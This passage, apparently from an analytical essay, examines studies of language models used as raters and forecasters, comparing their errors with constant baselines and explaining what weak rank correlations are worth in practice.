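They tested two explanations. One was that GPT-5 had no reference for what a 0 or a 5 looked like, so they added 30 example drawings to the prompt, five for each level. GPT-5 then scored 52% of the 5s correctly, up from 22%, but only 41% of the 0s, up from 35%. The other was that medical language made its scoring cautious, so they reworded the prompt as a test of image quality. The MAE rose to 0.82, and GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 5% of the drawings that deserved one.

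Zhang and colleagues conclude that this clustering is intrinsic to current multimodal LLMs. That seems too strong, because just 30 examples more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy on the best drawings. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may learn to avoid extreme ratings when developers train them on human preferences, but they didn't test this.

It isn't clear how much of the effect is central tendency. Zhang and colleagues measure compression with the slope of scores on labels. For a calibrated rater, this slope equals the skill score for squared error, so it is below 1 unless the rater makes no errors. They treat GPT-5's slope, which was 0.049 lower than the ViT's, as evidence of compression. But judging by the two models' RMSEs, GPT-5's skill score is 0.69 and the ViT's is 0.74, so the slopes of two calibrated raters with these errors would differ by about the same amount.

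If the relationship is roughly linear, a calibrated rater with a skill of 0.69 would give drawings labelled 0 an average score of about 0.8, and those labelled 5 an average of about 4.2. Based on the published counts, GPT-5's average was between 0.7 and 0.9 for the 0s and at most 4.0 for the 5s. Here too, uncertainty could explain most of the pull towards the middle. To check this properly, we would need the average label of the drawings that GPT-5 gave each score.

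The two ends of the scale may also need different explanations. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings labelled 5 and to 26 of those labelled 4, so it probably couldn't tell the 4s from the 5s. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5's use of the top score rules out a perceptual limitation, but a rater that recognised the best drawings and was merely reluctant to give a 5 should have given most of its 5s to those drawings.

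Avoidance of extreme scores is a more plausible explanation at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings labelled 0 but to only two of the 100 labelled 1, so it could distinguish many of the 0s from the 1s. It may have avoided the lowest score, or it may have applied the criterion for a 0, "not recognizable as a clock", more strictly than the clinicians did.

The balanced sample also makes compression look worse. An LLM whose scores suited the usual mix of patients could seem to score too close to the middle on a sample with equal numbers at every level.

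### Compressed marks can still be too spread out

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays out of 100 on seven criteria, such as content and organisation. Their marks varied much less than the human markers' did, with standard deviations only 28% to 76% as large.

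The compression was greatest when the models marked all the essays one after another in the same chat. Showing the models human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, didn't remove it. Random variation isn't the main explanation, because the models gave fairly similar marks when they marked the same essay again.

The LLM's mark rose by only 0.038 points on average for each extra point in the human mark. When the human mark was 50, the LLM's mark was about 16 points higher, and when the human mark was 80, it was about 13 points lower. Kay and colleagues conclude that LLMs can broadly tell better essays from weaker ones but compress the range of marks.

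Their figures suggest a less favourable conclusion. The 0.038 is the slope of scores on labels, which equals rk. A calibrated rater's spread ratio k equals r, so a slope of 0.038 would give a spread ratio of √0.038, or about 0.19. Even the most compressed LLM scores had a higher ratio, 0.28, so stretching them to match the human range would have increased their squared error.

This is only a rough calculation, because the 0.038 combines both models, all the prompts and all the criteria, and some combinations may have done better. Only one person marked each essay, so noise in the human marks also lowers the correlation. The researchers chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, which makes the LLMs' scores look more compressed than they would on a typical set.

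A narrow range is even harder to interpret without human labels. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Sheng (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro to rate the quality of 246 articles from leading information systems journals on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores averaged 8.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.50 and a range of 6.0 to 9.6. They clustered near the top of the scale rather than the middle, which may be appropriate for articles that had already passed peer review at top journals.

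Li and colleagues worry that such a narrow range makes it hard to tell articles apart. In their model, Gemini compresses the true scores evenly into a smaller interval and reports them in steps of 0.1. If the true scores averaged 8.5 and the lowest was 5, Gemini could distinguish articles whose true scores differed by at least 0.15. Compressing the scores evenly would therefore lose little detail and do little harm to the ranking, so if Gemini ranks the articles badly, there must be another reason.

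### Collapse during training

Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, give a clear example of a model collapsing to the mean. The task was to read an incorrect solution to a maths problem and predict how far through it the first mistake occurred, on a scale from 0 to 10. They fine-tuned NeoBERT, a small language model with 250 million parameters, on up to 500 examples. They also prompted GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 without fine-tuning them.

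They recommend the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures how closely the predictions match the labels themselves, not just how closely the two follow a straight line. It is 1 only if every prediction equals its label. A weak correlation lowers it, as does a difference in mean or spread between the predictions and the labels. It has the same covariance formula given earlier for QWK, so a constant prediction scores 0.

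In the plotted results, NeoBERT has a CCC of 0.01, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 with a detailed prompt. NeoBERT predicted almost the same value every time.

The table shows averages over three runs, with 500 training examples for NeoBERT. If we assume the predictions had no average bias, we can also estimate k and r from the other two columns.

| Model | MSE divided by the mean's | CCC | Estimated k | Estimated r |
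|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoBERT, fine-tuned | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1, detailed prompt | 1.13 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, detailed prompt | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.23 | 0.71 |

NeoBERT seems better than GPT-4.1 by squared error alone, though its scores contained almost no information about where the mistakes were. The few remaining differences between its scores may even have been too large, since its estimated spread ratio is more than twice its correlation.

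The two LLMs' scores were more spread out than the labels, the opposite of central tendency. The LLM judge in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* also gave larger differences than a human rater did, almost entirely because the two scored the raw decompiler output differently.

Tchuindjo and Khattab say that NeoBERT "hacked" the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A model that can't tell the items apart minimizes squared error by predicting the mean. But their loss function also included the CCC, which is zero for a constant prediction, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation.

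NeoBERT had probably not learned enough from so few examples. On another task, judging which of two AI-written answers was better, it also nearly collapsed with 500 examples, reaching a CCC of only 0.10. With 1,500 examples, its CCC rose to 0.66 and its squared error fell to 0.60 times that of predicting the mean. On essay grading, which requires less reasoning, 500 examples were enough for a CCC of 0.65.

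The CCC is good at exposing a collapsed model, but like QWK it favours a spread ratio of 1, so it penalises calibrated shrinkage.

### Heaped scores

LLMs sometimes use only a few of the available scores, which can be anywhere on the scale. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call this heaping in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. In one task, they asked LLMs to rate from 1 to 9 how negative American campaign adverts were about the opposing candidate. Llama-3.3-70B gave most adverts either a 1 or an 8.

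LLMs often choose multiples of 5 or 10 on scales from 0 to 100. This may come from their training data. In one large collection of training text, Licht and colleagues found the phrase "25 percent" about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

One remedy is expected-value scoring, the probability-weighted average that the LLM-Rubric study also tried:

score = Σ s · P(s) / Σ P(s)

where s runs over the levels of the scale. If an LLM gives a 60% probability to 8, 30% to 7 and 10% to 5, its score is 7.4 instead of 8. If the probabilities are accurate, the result is a calibrated prediction. It may therefore be closer to the middle of the scale than the original answer, and better for that reason.

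Licht and colleagues found that this usually improved the ranking and reduced the error, but it barely helped Llama-3.3-70B. That model gave its first choice so much probability that the other scores had almost no weight. On the campaign adverts, its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.89, close to Qwen-2.5-72B's 0.91. But its RMSE was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice Qwen's 0.13.

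Expected-value scoring also requires access to the LLM's probabilities, which companies often restrict. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely answers, and for more than 90% of the texts, these didn't include all nine scores.

A simpler approach is to ask the LLM for a score several times and average the answers. In one of Tchuindjo and Khattab's tests on the maths task, averaging three answers reduced GPT-4.1's squared error from 1.29 to 1.01 times the error from always predicting the mean, and GPT-5's from 0.58 to 0.51 times. Averaging can't help much if the model gives the same answer every time.

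## Where have language models lost to the constant, and where have they beaten it?

Few studies report how a constant would have done, but in those that do, language models have clearly beaten it in some cases and lost to it in others. Each skill score in this section is calculated from the error measure used in that study.

### Exam questions

The difficulty of exam questions is one of the hardest targets on record to predict. The 2024 competition described earlier used questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take to qualify for practice. Seventeen teams took part, each submitting up to three sets of predictions (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024, *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*). The continuous target was the proportion of students who answered a question correctly, rescaled so that higher numbers meant harder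 questions.

The winning system had an RMSE of 0.299, against 0.311 for the training mean, a skill score of 0.04. Gombert, Menzel and colleagues (2024), who built that system, report in *Predicting Item Difficulty and Item Response Time with Scalar-mixed Transformer Encoder Models* that the training mean ranked 16th of 43. Fifteen entries beat it, one by less than 0.001, and 27 or 28 did worse, depending on whether the 43 include the training mean.

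The winning system was a fine-tuned version of ELECTRA, a small language model from 2020. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the true difficulties. By the error formula, that correlation can lower the constant's RMSE by at most 4%, and ELECTRA achieved this. Only more information about the questions could have improved it noticeably. Another of the team's entries, based on the model DeBERTa, had a correlation of 0.21 and finished one place below the constant.

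Even the winner's small advantage is uncertain. With 201 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.27 is about 0.14 to 0.39, which corresponds to a best possible gain of 1% to 8%. The winner was also the best of 43 entries, so it was probably a little lucky.

The same teams did much better at predicting how many seconds students spent on each question. The constant's RMSE was 31.7 seconds and the winner's was 23.9, which gives the winner a skill score of 0.24. Only 9 or 10 of the 34 entries did worse than the constant. The winner was an ordinary BERT model that read the question and the correct answer and used none of the special techniques other teams tried.

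Response time may be easier to predict partly because long questions take longer to read. One team found that length-related features were among the most useful for predicting it. Difficulty may be harder to predict because the students were so able. Yaneva and colleagues point out that most of them answered most of the questions correctly, and suggest that models might do better on school exams, where ability varies more.

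The reported error of a constant can be wrong. When Gombert and colleagues tested their models on the training questions, they reported an RMSE of 23.05 for their best response-time model and 46.87 for their constant, which would give the model a skill score of 0.51. But the model's correlation was 0.63, and a model with that correlation can have an RMSE at most about 22% lower than that of the mean. The constant's error should therefore have been about 30 seconds at most, close to the 31.7 that the organisers reported for the test questions. The figure of 46.87 is probably a mistake, and it makes the model look more than twice as skilful as it was.

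### Asking an LLM how hard a question is

In *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) later tried GPT-4 on the same 201 questions. Its RMSE was 0.356, or 0.355 with example questions in the prompt, so its skill score was −0.14 either way. Phi-3, a smaller LLM, did worse after full fine-tuning on the training questions, with an RMSE of 0.382 and a skill score of −0.23.

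The paper compares these results with the competition's winner instead of the constant. It reports that GPT-4's error was 19% higher than the winner's, but doesn't mention that it was also 14% higher than the error from predicting the mean every time. The best new result, an RMSE of 0.293 (a skill score of 0.06), came from averaging two BERT models trained on artificially varied copies of the questions. Li, Jiao and colleagues report results for more than 20 models on these questions, so some of the improvement over the constant may also be luck.

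An LLM can still be useful for this task if it answers the questions instead of rating them. The team that came second in the competition had ChatGPT answer each question as a medical student under several conditions, such as with a fifth of the important words missing. The team turned the results into more than 40 features for a regression model, which had an RMSE of 0.303 and a skill score of 0.03. That is a tiny improvement over the constant, but GPT-4's direct estimates did far worse than the constant. One likely reason for the difference is that the regression could learn from the training questions how little weight to give each feature.

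A larger set of questions doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yaneva and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 12,038 questions from the same exam, in which the best model had an RMSE of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for the constant. That is a skill score of 0.05, almost the same as in the competition.

### Reading tests

Item difficulty looks much easier to predict for reading tests. In *Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading Comprehension Items*, Kapoor, Truong and colleagues (2025) studied 1,076 multiple-choice questions from school tests in New York and Texas. Their constant had an RMSE of 0.92, while their best model had an RMSE of 0.59 on held-out questions, a skill score of 0.36. The abstract gives an RMSE of 0.52, but that matches the model's error on its training questions.

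The model was a regression that used the state, grade and year of the test, measures of the passage's complexity, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. But state, grade and year alone, with no information about the question, achieved about 85% of the total improvement, with an RMSE of 0.64.

This follows largely from how the researchers defined difficulty. Pupils in every grade answered roughly 60% of their questions correctly. To put all the questions on one scale, the researchers adjusted each question's percentage for the average reading ability of the grade. A question that 60% of eighth-graders answered correctly therefore counts as much harder than one that 60% of third-graders did. As a result, a model can predict much of a question's difficulty from the grade alone.

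The full model's error is only 8% lower than the 0.64 from state, grade and year. Embeddings from ModernBERT, a small language model, had an error of 0.62 on their own, but they may have worked partly by revealing the grade, since older pupils get harder passages. As with essay prompts, a single constant for all the questions is too weak a baseline when the groups differ this much.

Without a constant baseline, an error is even harder to interpret. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an RMSE of 0.891 on the Chinese data and 1.037 on the German data for a 2026 competition on vocabulary difficulty. The German predictions may have been worse, or the German labels may have varied more.

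### Peer-review ratings

Reviewers' ratings of scientific papers are ordinal and heavily bunched. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI reviewers on 1,000 papers from two machine learning conferences, with ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. It reports the MAE of each AI reviewer but not of a constant baseline, which we can calculate because it also reports how many human reviews gave each rating.

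| Rating | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2 | 390 | 954 | 1,620 | 691 | 9 |

The median is 6, and always answering 6 gives an MAE of 0.97. Thirteen of the 15 AI reviewers did worse, although DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model nearly matched it, both at 0.98. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both had an MAE of 1.14, a skill score of −0.18. The MAE was 1.52 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.68 for a GPT-5 system designed to review papers automatically.

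This constant is an oracle, but a constant chosen from the training data would probably have been the same, since 6 is much more common than any other rating. The comparison also assumes that the published errors measure distance from individual reviews. If they measure distance from each paper's average rating, the constant would do better, because averaging moves the labels closer to the middle. The two models that beat the constant might then no longer beat it, and the other models would still lose to it.

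Those two were DeepReviewer-14B, with an MAE of 0.85, and OpenReviewer-8B, with 0.86. Their developers had fine-tuned both on human reviews, but two other fine-tuned reviewers did worse, with MAEs of 1.10 and 1.29.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, had an MAE of 1.03, which was lower than GPT-5.2's. But its reviews were less useful. On average, they mentioned 25% of the weaknesses raised by the human reviewer it agreed with most, compared with 42% for GPT-5.2. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that models can match the typical ratings without reviewing papers well. The constant supports their point, because it has a lower MAE than both models even though it doesn't depend on the papers' content.

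The prompt's wording also had a large effect on the ratings. With a neutral prompt, the Qwen and Llama models gave mostly 8s and 10s, so the researchers told the models to be strict. A model's MAE therefore depends partly on how far the prompt lowers its ratings. A rank correlation would have shown whether GPT-5.2 was better than Qwen3-8B at telling strong papers from weak ones, but the researchers measured rating accuracy only by MAE.

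### Forecasts of benchmark scores

GPT-5 clearly beat the constant at predicting other LLMs' benchmark scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They removed each benchmark's name, described the task in words, and asked models to predict the score on a continuous scale from 0 to 100.

| Predictor | MAE, 2023–24 results | Skill | MAE, 2025 results | Skill |
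|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set mean | 21.4 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 0.31 | 14.8 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 0.08 | 19.6 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 22.9 | −0.07 | 22.5 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | −0.05 | 19.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.5 | −0.10 | 21.4 | 0.07 |
| Embeddings with nearest neighbours | 19.9 | 0.07 | 21.2 | 0.08 |

The 2025 results came out after GPT-5's training data ended, and GPT-5 predicted them about as well as the older ones, so its success can't come mainly from memorizing published scores.

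The baseline is an oracle, which favours the constant, but it uses the mean, although the median minimises MAE. The true skill scores may therefore be slightly lower than those in the table. GPT-5's lead is too large for this to matter much, but it could matter for the Qwen models. Three of the Qwen settings lost to the constant in the earlier results and beat it in the later ones, so a single test set could have supported either conclusion.

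People found the task hard too. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students each predicted 20 scores. Their MAE was 19.6, compared with 21.7 for the constant, for a skill score of 0.10. GPT-5's error on the same items was lower than the students'.

When two results differed only in which part of a benchmark they covered, GPT-5 also picked the one with the higher score much more often than chance. So it wasn't just recognising broad types of task and predicting the usual score for each.

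### Damages in human rights cases

LLMs did far worse at predicting sums of money. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict the number of euros the European Court of Human Rights had awarded for suffering and other intangible harm. The models saw the facts of each case and which rights the state had violated, but not how much the applicants had asked for. The test set has 2,897 cases, and the training set 10,217 earlier ones.

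The awards are extremely skewed, which makes the choice of constant unusually important. About a third of the test cases ended with no award, and only 4% of awards were above €50,000.

| Predictor | MAE (€) | Skill | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained | 9,881 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, step by step | 10,782 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Training median | 11,006 | 0 | undefined |
| Always zero | 11,713 | −0.06 | undefined |
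| Training mean | 14,940 | −0.36 | undefined |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 16,266 | −0.48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, step by step | 19,080 | −0.73 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 25,438 | −1.31 | 0.14 |

Pu and colleagues tested 16 combinations of LLM and prompting method in their main comparison, including two with agents that could look up similar cases. Four of the 16 beat the training mean, but only one beat the median, and its 2% advantage wasn't reliable. Even predicting that nobody would receive any money had a lower MAE than 14 of the 16.

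The best system, CatBoost, combines many decision trees and is not a language model. It used a table of facts about each case, such as the number of applicants and how long the violation lasted. Its lead over the median was statistically significant but small, partly because no system predicted the largest awards well. The 118 cases with awards above €50,000 account for about half of CatBoost's total error.

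Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest Pearson correlation of any system in the main comparison, but its MAE was 73% higher than the constant's and its R squared was −1.63. If its predictions had no average bias, the error formula implies that their standard deviation was about 1.9 times that of the real awards. The best ratio for its correlation would have been 0.53. With ideal rescaling, its R squared would be 0.28, higher than the 0.20 of the best system in the study. That estimate is fragile because a few huge awards can dominate a Pearson correlation, and the model's rank correlation was only 0.29, compared with 0.53 for CatBoost.

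Some of the LLMs' errors came from multiplying by the number of applicants. In one case with 195 applicants, the Court awarded €7,500 in total and Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1,500,000. That error alone adds about €515 to the model's average error over all 2,897 cases. The models also rarely predicted zero awards, though the reasons for a zero award were often in the part of the judgment they weren't given.

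Examples didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.4 also saw up to five similar cases with their awards, its MAE rose from 16,266 to 22,051. The same change lowered the MAE of GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, from 16,748 to 11,674. Information that gave the answer away did help. Given the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning about compensation, the Qwen3.5-Plus agent reached an MAE of 8,810.

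### Forecasts of experiments

When the target is a change, the natural constant is often zero. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the details of a machine learning experiment and a planned change to it, such as different features or more training. The model predicted how much the change would raise or lower the result. The study compares these forecasts with two constants, one that always predicts no effect and one that always predicts the same direction.

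In one part of the study, the model sorted the effects of 30 follow-up experiments into four classes. It was right 11 times, the same number as always choosing the most common class, so its skill score was 0. Thirty cases are too few to say much more, since the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 22% to 54%.

In the same set of experiments, the model's stated predictions had the right direction 58% to 60% of the time. Ning and colleagues found that this kind of accuracy closely followed how often effects went in the more common direction, so a forecaster who always named that direction would have done about as well.

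The study mainly tested whether a written explanation of why a change should work makes the forecast more accurate. On a set of experiments about the toxicity of molecules, the explanations cut the average difference between two forecasts of the same experiment by 65%, but the MAE fell only from 0.0206 to 0.0204. Consistent forecasts can therefore be just as wrong as inconsistent ones, which is a reason to compare a model with a constant even when the model gives the same answer every time.

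### The cases side by side

The table below puts these results next to four from earlier sections: the clock drawings, the TOEFL essays, the Hemingway sentences, and users' satisfaction with the Azure chatbots. An asterisk marks a general-purpose LLM whose developer has since released a newer generation. "Trained" means the model learned from labels for the same task rather than only following a prompt.

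| Task | Target | Test items | Model | Constant's error | Model's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock drawings | ordinal | 597 | GPT-5* | MAE 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| TOEFL essays | ordinal | 12,100 | Gemma 3 27B*, trained | MAE 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Benchmark scores, 2025 | continuous | 1,523 | GPT-5* | MAE 23.0 | 14.8 | 0.36 |
| Reading-test difficulty | continuous | 1,076, cross-validated | regression with embeddings, trained | RMSE 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
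| Exam response time | continuous | 201 | BERT, trained | RMSE 31.7 | 23.9 | 0.24 |
| Peer-review ratings | ordinal | 1,000 papers | DeepReviewer-14B, trained | MAE 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Damages | continuous | 2,897 | CatBoost, trained | MAE 11,006 | 9,881 | 0.10 |
| Exam difficulty, 2019 | continuous | 12,038 including training | regression on text features, trained | RMSE 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.05 |
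| Exam difficulty, 2024 | continuous | 201 | ELECTRA, trained | RMSE 0.311 | 0.299 | 0.04 |
| Damages | continuous | 2,897 | Qwen3.5-9B* | MAE 11,006 | 10,782 | 0.02 |
| Effects of experiments | four classes | 30 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% wrong | 63% wrong | 0 |
| Peer-review ratings | ordinal | 1,000 papers | Qwen3-8B* | MAE 0.97 | 1.03 | −0.06 |
| Chatbot satisfaction | ordinal | 223 dialogues | GPT-3.5 Turbo* | RMSE 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
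| Exam difficulty, 2024 | continuous | 201 | GPT-4* | RMSE 0.311 | 0.356 | −0.14 |
| Peer-review ratings | ordinal | 1,000 papers | GPT-5.2* | MAE 0.97 | 1.14 | −0.18 |
| Hemingway sentences | ordinal | 1,923 | Gemma 4 31B | MAE 0.597 | 0.822 | −0.38 |
| Damages | continuous | 2,897 | GPT-5.4* | MAE 11,006 | 16,266 | −0.48 |

GPT-5 beat the constant twice, both times on labels that varied a lot. The clock drawings were a balanced sample, and the benchmark scores could fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Prompted models lost to the constant on the Hemingway sentences and the peer reviews, where most labels are on two or three levels. This pattern is rough, because there are few cases and the models differ between them, but it is what the arithmetic predicts.

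Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.4 has one of the worst scores in the table and GPT-5 has the best, so the task seems to matter more than the model's generation. But most of the LLMs in the table are out of date, and current ones may do better.

### What share of LLM raters would lose?

Nobody knows how often language models lose to a constant, because most of the comparisons come from studies where researchers chose to report one, and those studies may not be typical. Researchers may be more likely to include a constant when a task is known to be hard, as with exam questions, or when their model beats it easily. Many papers compare an LLM only with other LLMs or with the previous best system. The peer-review study and the clock-drawing audit both included a constant. GPT-5 beat it easily in one and nearly every model lost to it in the other, which the models' errors alone would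 not have shown.

If a paper doesn't report a constant baseline, readers can often calculate it themselves. A count of the labels at each level is enough for every constant in this section's ordinal comparisons. If a paper gives only the standard deviation of the labels, that is an upper limit on the MAE of always predicting their median, so any rater with a higher MAE than the standard deviation must lose to the median. In the ten-essay example, the teacher's grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the LLM's MAE is 1.0, so the LLM loses to the median.

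## What does a weak rank correlation tell us?

A rater that predicts labels less accurately than a constant often still has a positive rank correlation with them. Ratings with a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 hardly improve predictions of individual labels, but they can help people decide which items to read, fund or check first. Researchers disagree about whether predicting individual labels or prioritizing items matters more, as psychologists already did in the 1940s.

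### What a correlation is worth in practice

Suppose scores and labels follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning both are bell-shaped and a straight line describes their relationship. The table shows what a rater can achieve at different correlations. The "chosen fifth" is the 20% of items with the highest scores.

| Correlation | Random pairs in the right order | Share of the chosen fifth that belongs in the true top fifth | Average label of the chosen fifth, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest possible cut in RMSE |
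|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 28% | 0.28 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 33% | 0.42 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% | 0.70 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 56% | 0.98 | 29% |

A constant prediction does no better than the first row. It gives every item the same score, so anyone who has to choose a fifth of the items must pick at random.

The pair percentages come from a simple fact about differences. For two random items, the difference between their scores and the difference between their labels also have a correlation of r. The chance that both differences have the same sign is

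1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At a correlation of 0.3, the rater puts about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Only some of the mistakes are on pairs with close labels. Even when one item's label is a standard deviation above the mean and the other's is a standard deviation below it, the rater orders them correctly only 67% of the time.

Selecting the top fifth by score raises the average label even when the correlation is weak. In a normal distribution, the top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Labels rise by an average of r standard deviations for each standard deviation that the scores rise, so the labels of the chosen fifth average 1.40r standard deviations above the mean. If a teacher's grades have a standard deviation of 0.8, a rater with a correlation of 0.3 would choose essays whose grades average about a third of a level above the mean,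 though two-thirds of those essays wouldn't belong in the top fifth.

The r in these formulas is Pearson's, but Spearman's rho is almost the same under this model (0.29 when r is 0.3). Kendall's tau is lower, at 0.19, and is easier to interpret because (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order, though ties make this approximate. For the ten essays, tau is 0.29, which converts to 65%. Among the pairs that the teacher graded differently, the LLM put 66% in the right order, counting each of its ties as half.

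### How weak correlations come to look strong

Few papers convert their correlations in this way. More often they report that a correlation is statistically significant, which means only that a correlation that large would rarely appear if the true correlation were zero. The grant study by Thelwall and colleagues had 2,267 applications. With that many items, a correlation of 0.04 is significant at the 5% level, even though it puts only 51% of pairs in the right order.

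Small samples have the opposite problem. With 58 items, only correlations above about 0.26 are significant. If a rater's true correlation is 0.2, every significant positive result from a study of that size overestimates it.

The usual confidence interval for a correlation uses a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.3 and 58 items, z is 0.31 and its 95% interval is 0.31 ± 0.26. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is about 0.05 to 0.52. The rater could be ordering 51% of pairs correctly or 67%, and the gain from choosing the top fifth could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.73 standard deviations. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.05 would take nearly 1,300 items. Intervals for Spearman's rho are slightly wider.

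*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Hallmen and André had LLMs rate simulated counselling sessions, and tried telling one of them to use the full scale. On 30 sessions, this raised the correlation between its overall grade and the experts' ratings from 0.35 to 0.48. On all 195 sessions, the correlation rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, and some of its other scores became less accurate. With 30 sessions, the confidence interval around 0.35 runs from about zero to 0.63, so the original improvement could easily be due to chance.

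Verbal labels don't help much either. Researchers often follow the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a correlation of 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, but he was describing what is typical in the behavioural sciences, where few correlations are high. A correlation that is medium by that standard may be far too weak for grading an exam.

### Hull, Brogden and the value of a test

Employers use tests to predict how well applicants will do a job, and the correlation between test scores and later performance is typically below 0.5. In a 1928 textbook, the psychologist Clark Hull judged such tests by an index of forecasting efficiency:

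1 − √(1 − r²)

This index is the last column of the table above. It is the percentage by which a perfectly rescaled test reduces RMSE compared with predicting average performance for everyone, so Hull was comparing tests with a constant baseline. He noted that the index is small for correlations below 0.5. At 0.3 it is only 5%, which makes a test seem nearly worthless.

In 1946, another psychologist, Hubert Brogden, argued that the correlation itself measures how efficiently a test selects people. An employer needs to hire a group that performs well on average, which doesn't require predicting exactly how well each applicant will perform.

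Brogden reasoned that if average performance rises in a straight line with test scores, a group whose scores average m standard deviations above the mean will perform rm standard deviations above the mean on average. If performance and test scores also have distributions of the same shape, hiring the same number of people with perfect foresight would raise that average to m. The test therefore achieves a share r of the gain from perfect selection, which at a correlation of 0.3 is 30%, six times Hull's figure.

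Also in the 1940s, Richardson's *The Interpretation of a Test Validity Coefficient in Terms of Increased Efficiency* measured a test by how much more effective, in total, the people it selected were than people chosen by chance. A constant would score zero on this measure, because it rates everyone the same and so leaves the selection to chance.

Hull and Brogden were both right about the arithmetic, and their measures suit different decisions. Hull's suits anyone who has to act on each prediction. *Correlation and prediction* (1993), an article for orthodontists, recommends his index over r² for judging computer predictions based on skull X-rays. An orthodontist has to plan treatment for each patient and can't select only the most promising fifth.

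Following Brogden, personnel psychologists often treat a test's economic value as proportional to its correlation with performance. The gain also depends on the share of applicants the employer can reject. With a correlation of 0.3, hiring the top fifth raises average performance by 0.42 standard deviations, while hiring the top four-fifths raises it by only 0.10. Similarly, an LLM that ranks grant applications is most useful to a funder that rejects nearly all of them.

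Estimates for a whole economy are more doubtful. In a 1983 report, the psychologist John Hunter estimated that employers who hired through the US Employment Service could gain $79.36 billion a year from ability testing. A later review questioned the size of such estimates. One employer can gain by choosing the best applicants, but most of the people it rejects will work somewhere else.

### Grant applications

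Thelwall and colleagues use rank correlation as their only measure because LLMs tend to give higher scores than experts. They add that a funder could convert the LLM scores to the human scale by subtracting one correction factor and multiplying by another.

The table shows their average rank correlations across four funding calls. Gemma's score is the average of ten answers to differently worded prompts. Reviewers score every application, and then panellists score the shortlisted ones before meeting to choose which to fund.

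| Scores compared | Average Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B and the panellists' average | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B and one panellist | 0.14 |
| One panellist and another | 0.38 |

Gemma's scores have a correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, a little below the correlation between reviewers. Their correlation with the average of several reviewers is 0.26, slightly above the correlation between reviewers, but that average is less noisy than a single reviewer's score. The 0.19 is still respectable, because Gemma saw only two sections of each application.

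Panellists agree with each other much more than reviewers do. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists may use the scale more consistently. Another possible reason is that they see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their judgements aren't independent.

Kendall's tau between Gemma's scores and the reviewers' average scores is 0.15 to 0.22. By Thelwall and colleagues' conversion, this means Gemma puts 57% to 61% of pairs of applications in the right order. If the normal model is roughly right, funding the fifth of applications that Gemma scores highest, rather than a random fifth, would raise the average reviewer score of funded applications by about 0.37 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on the six-point scale.

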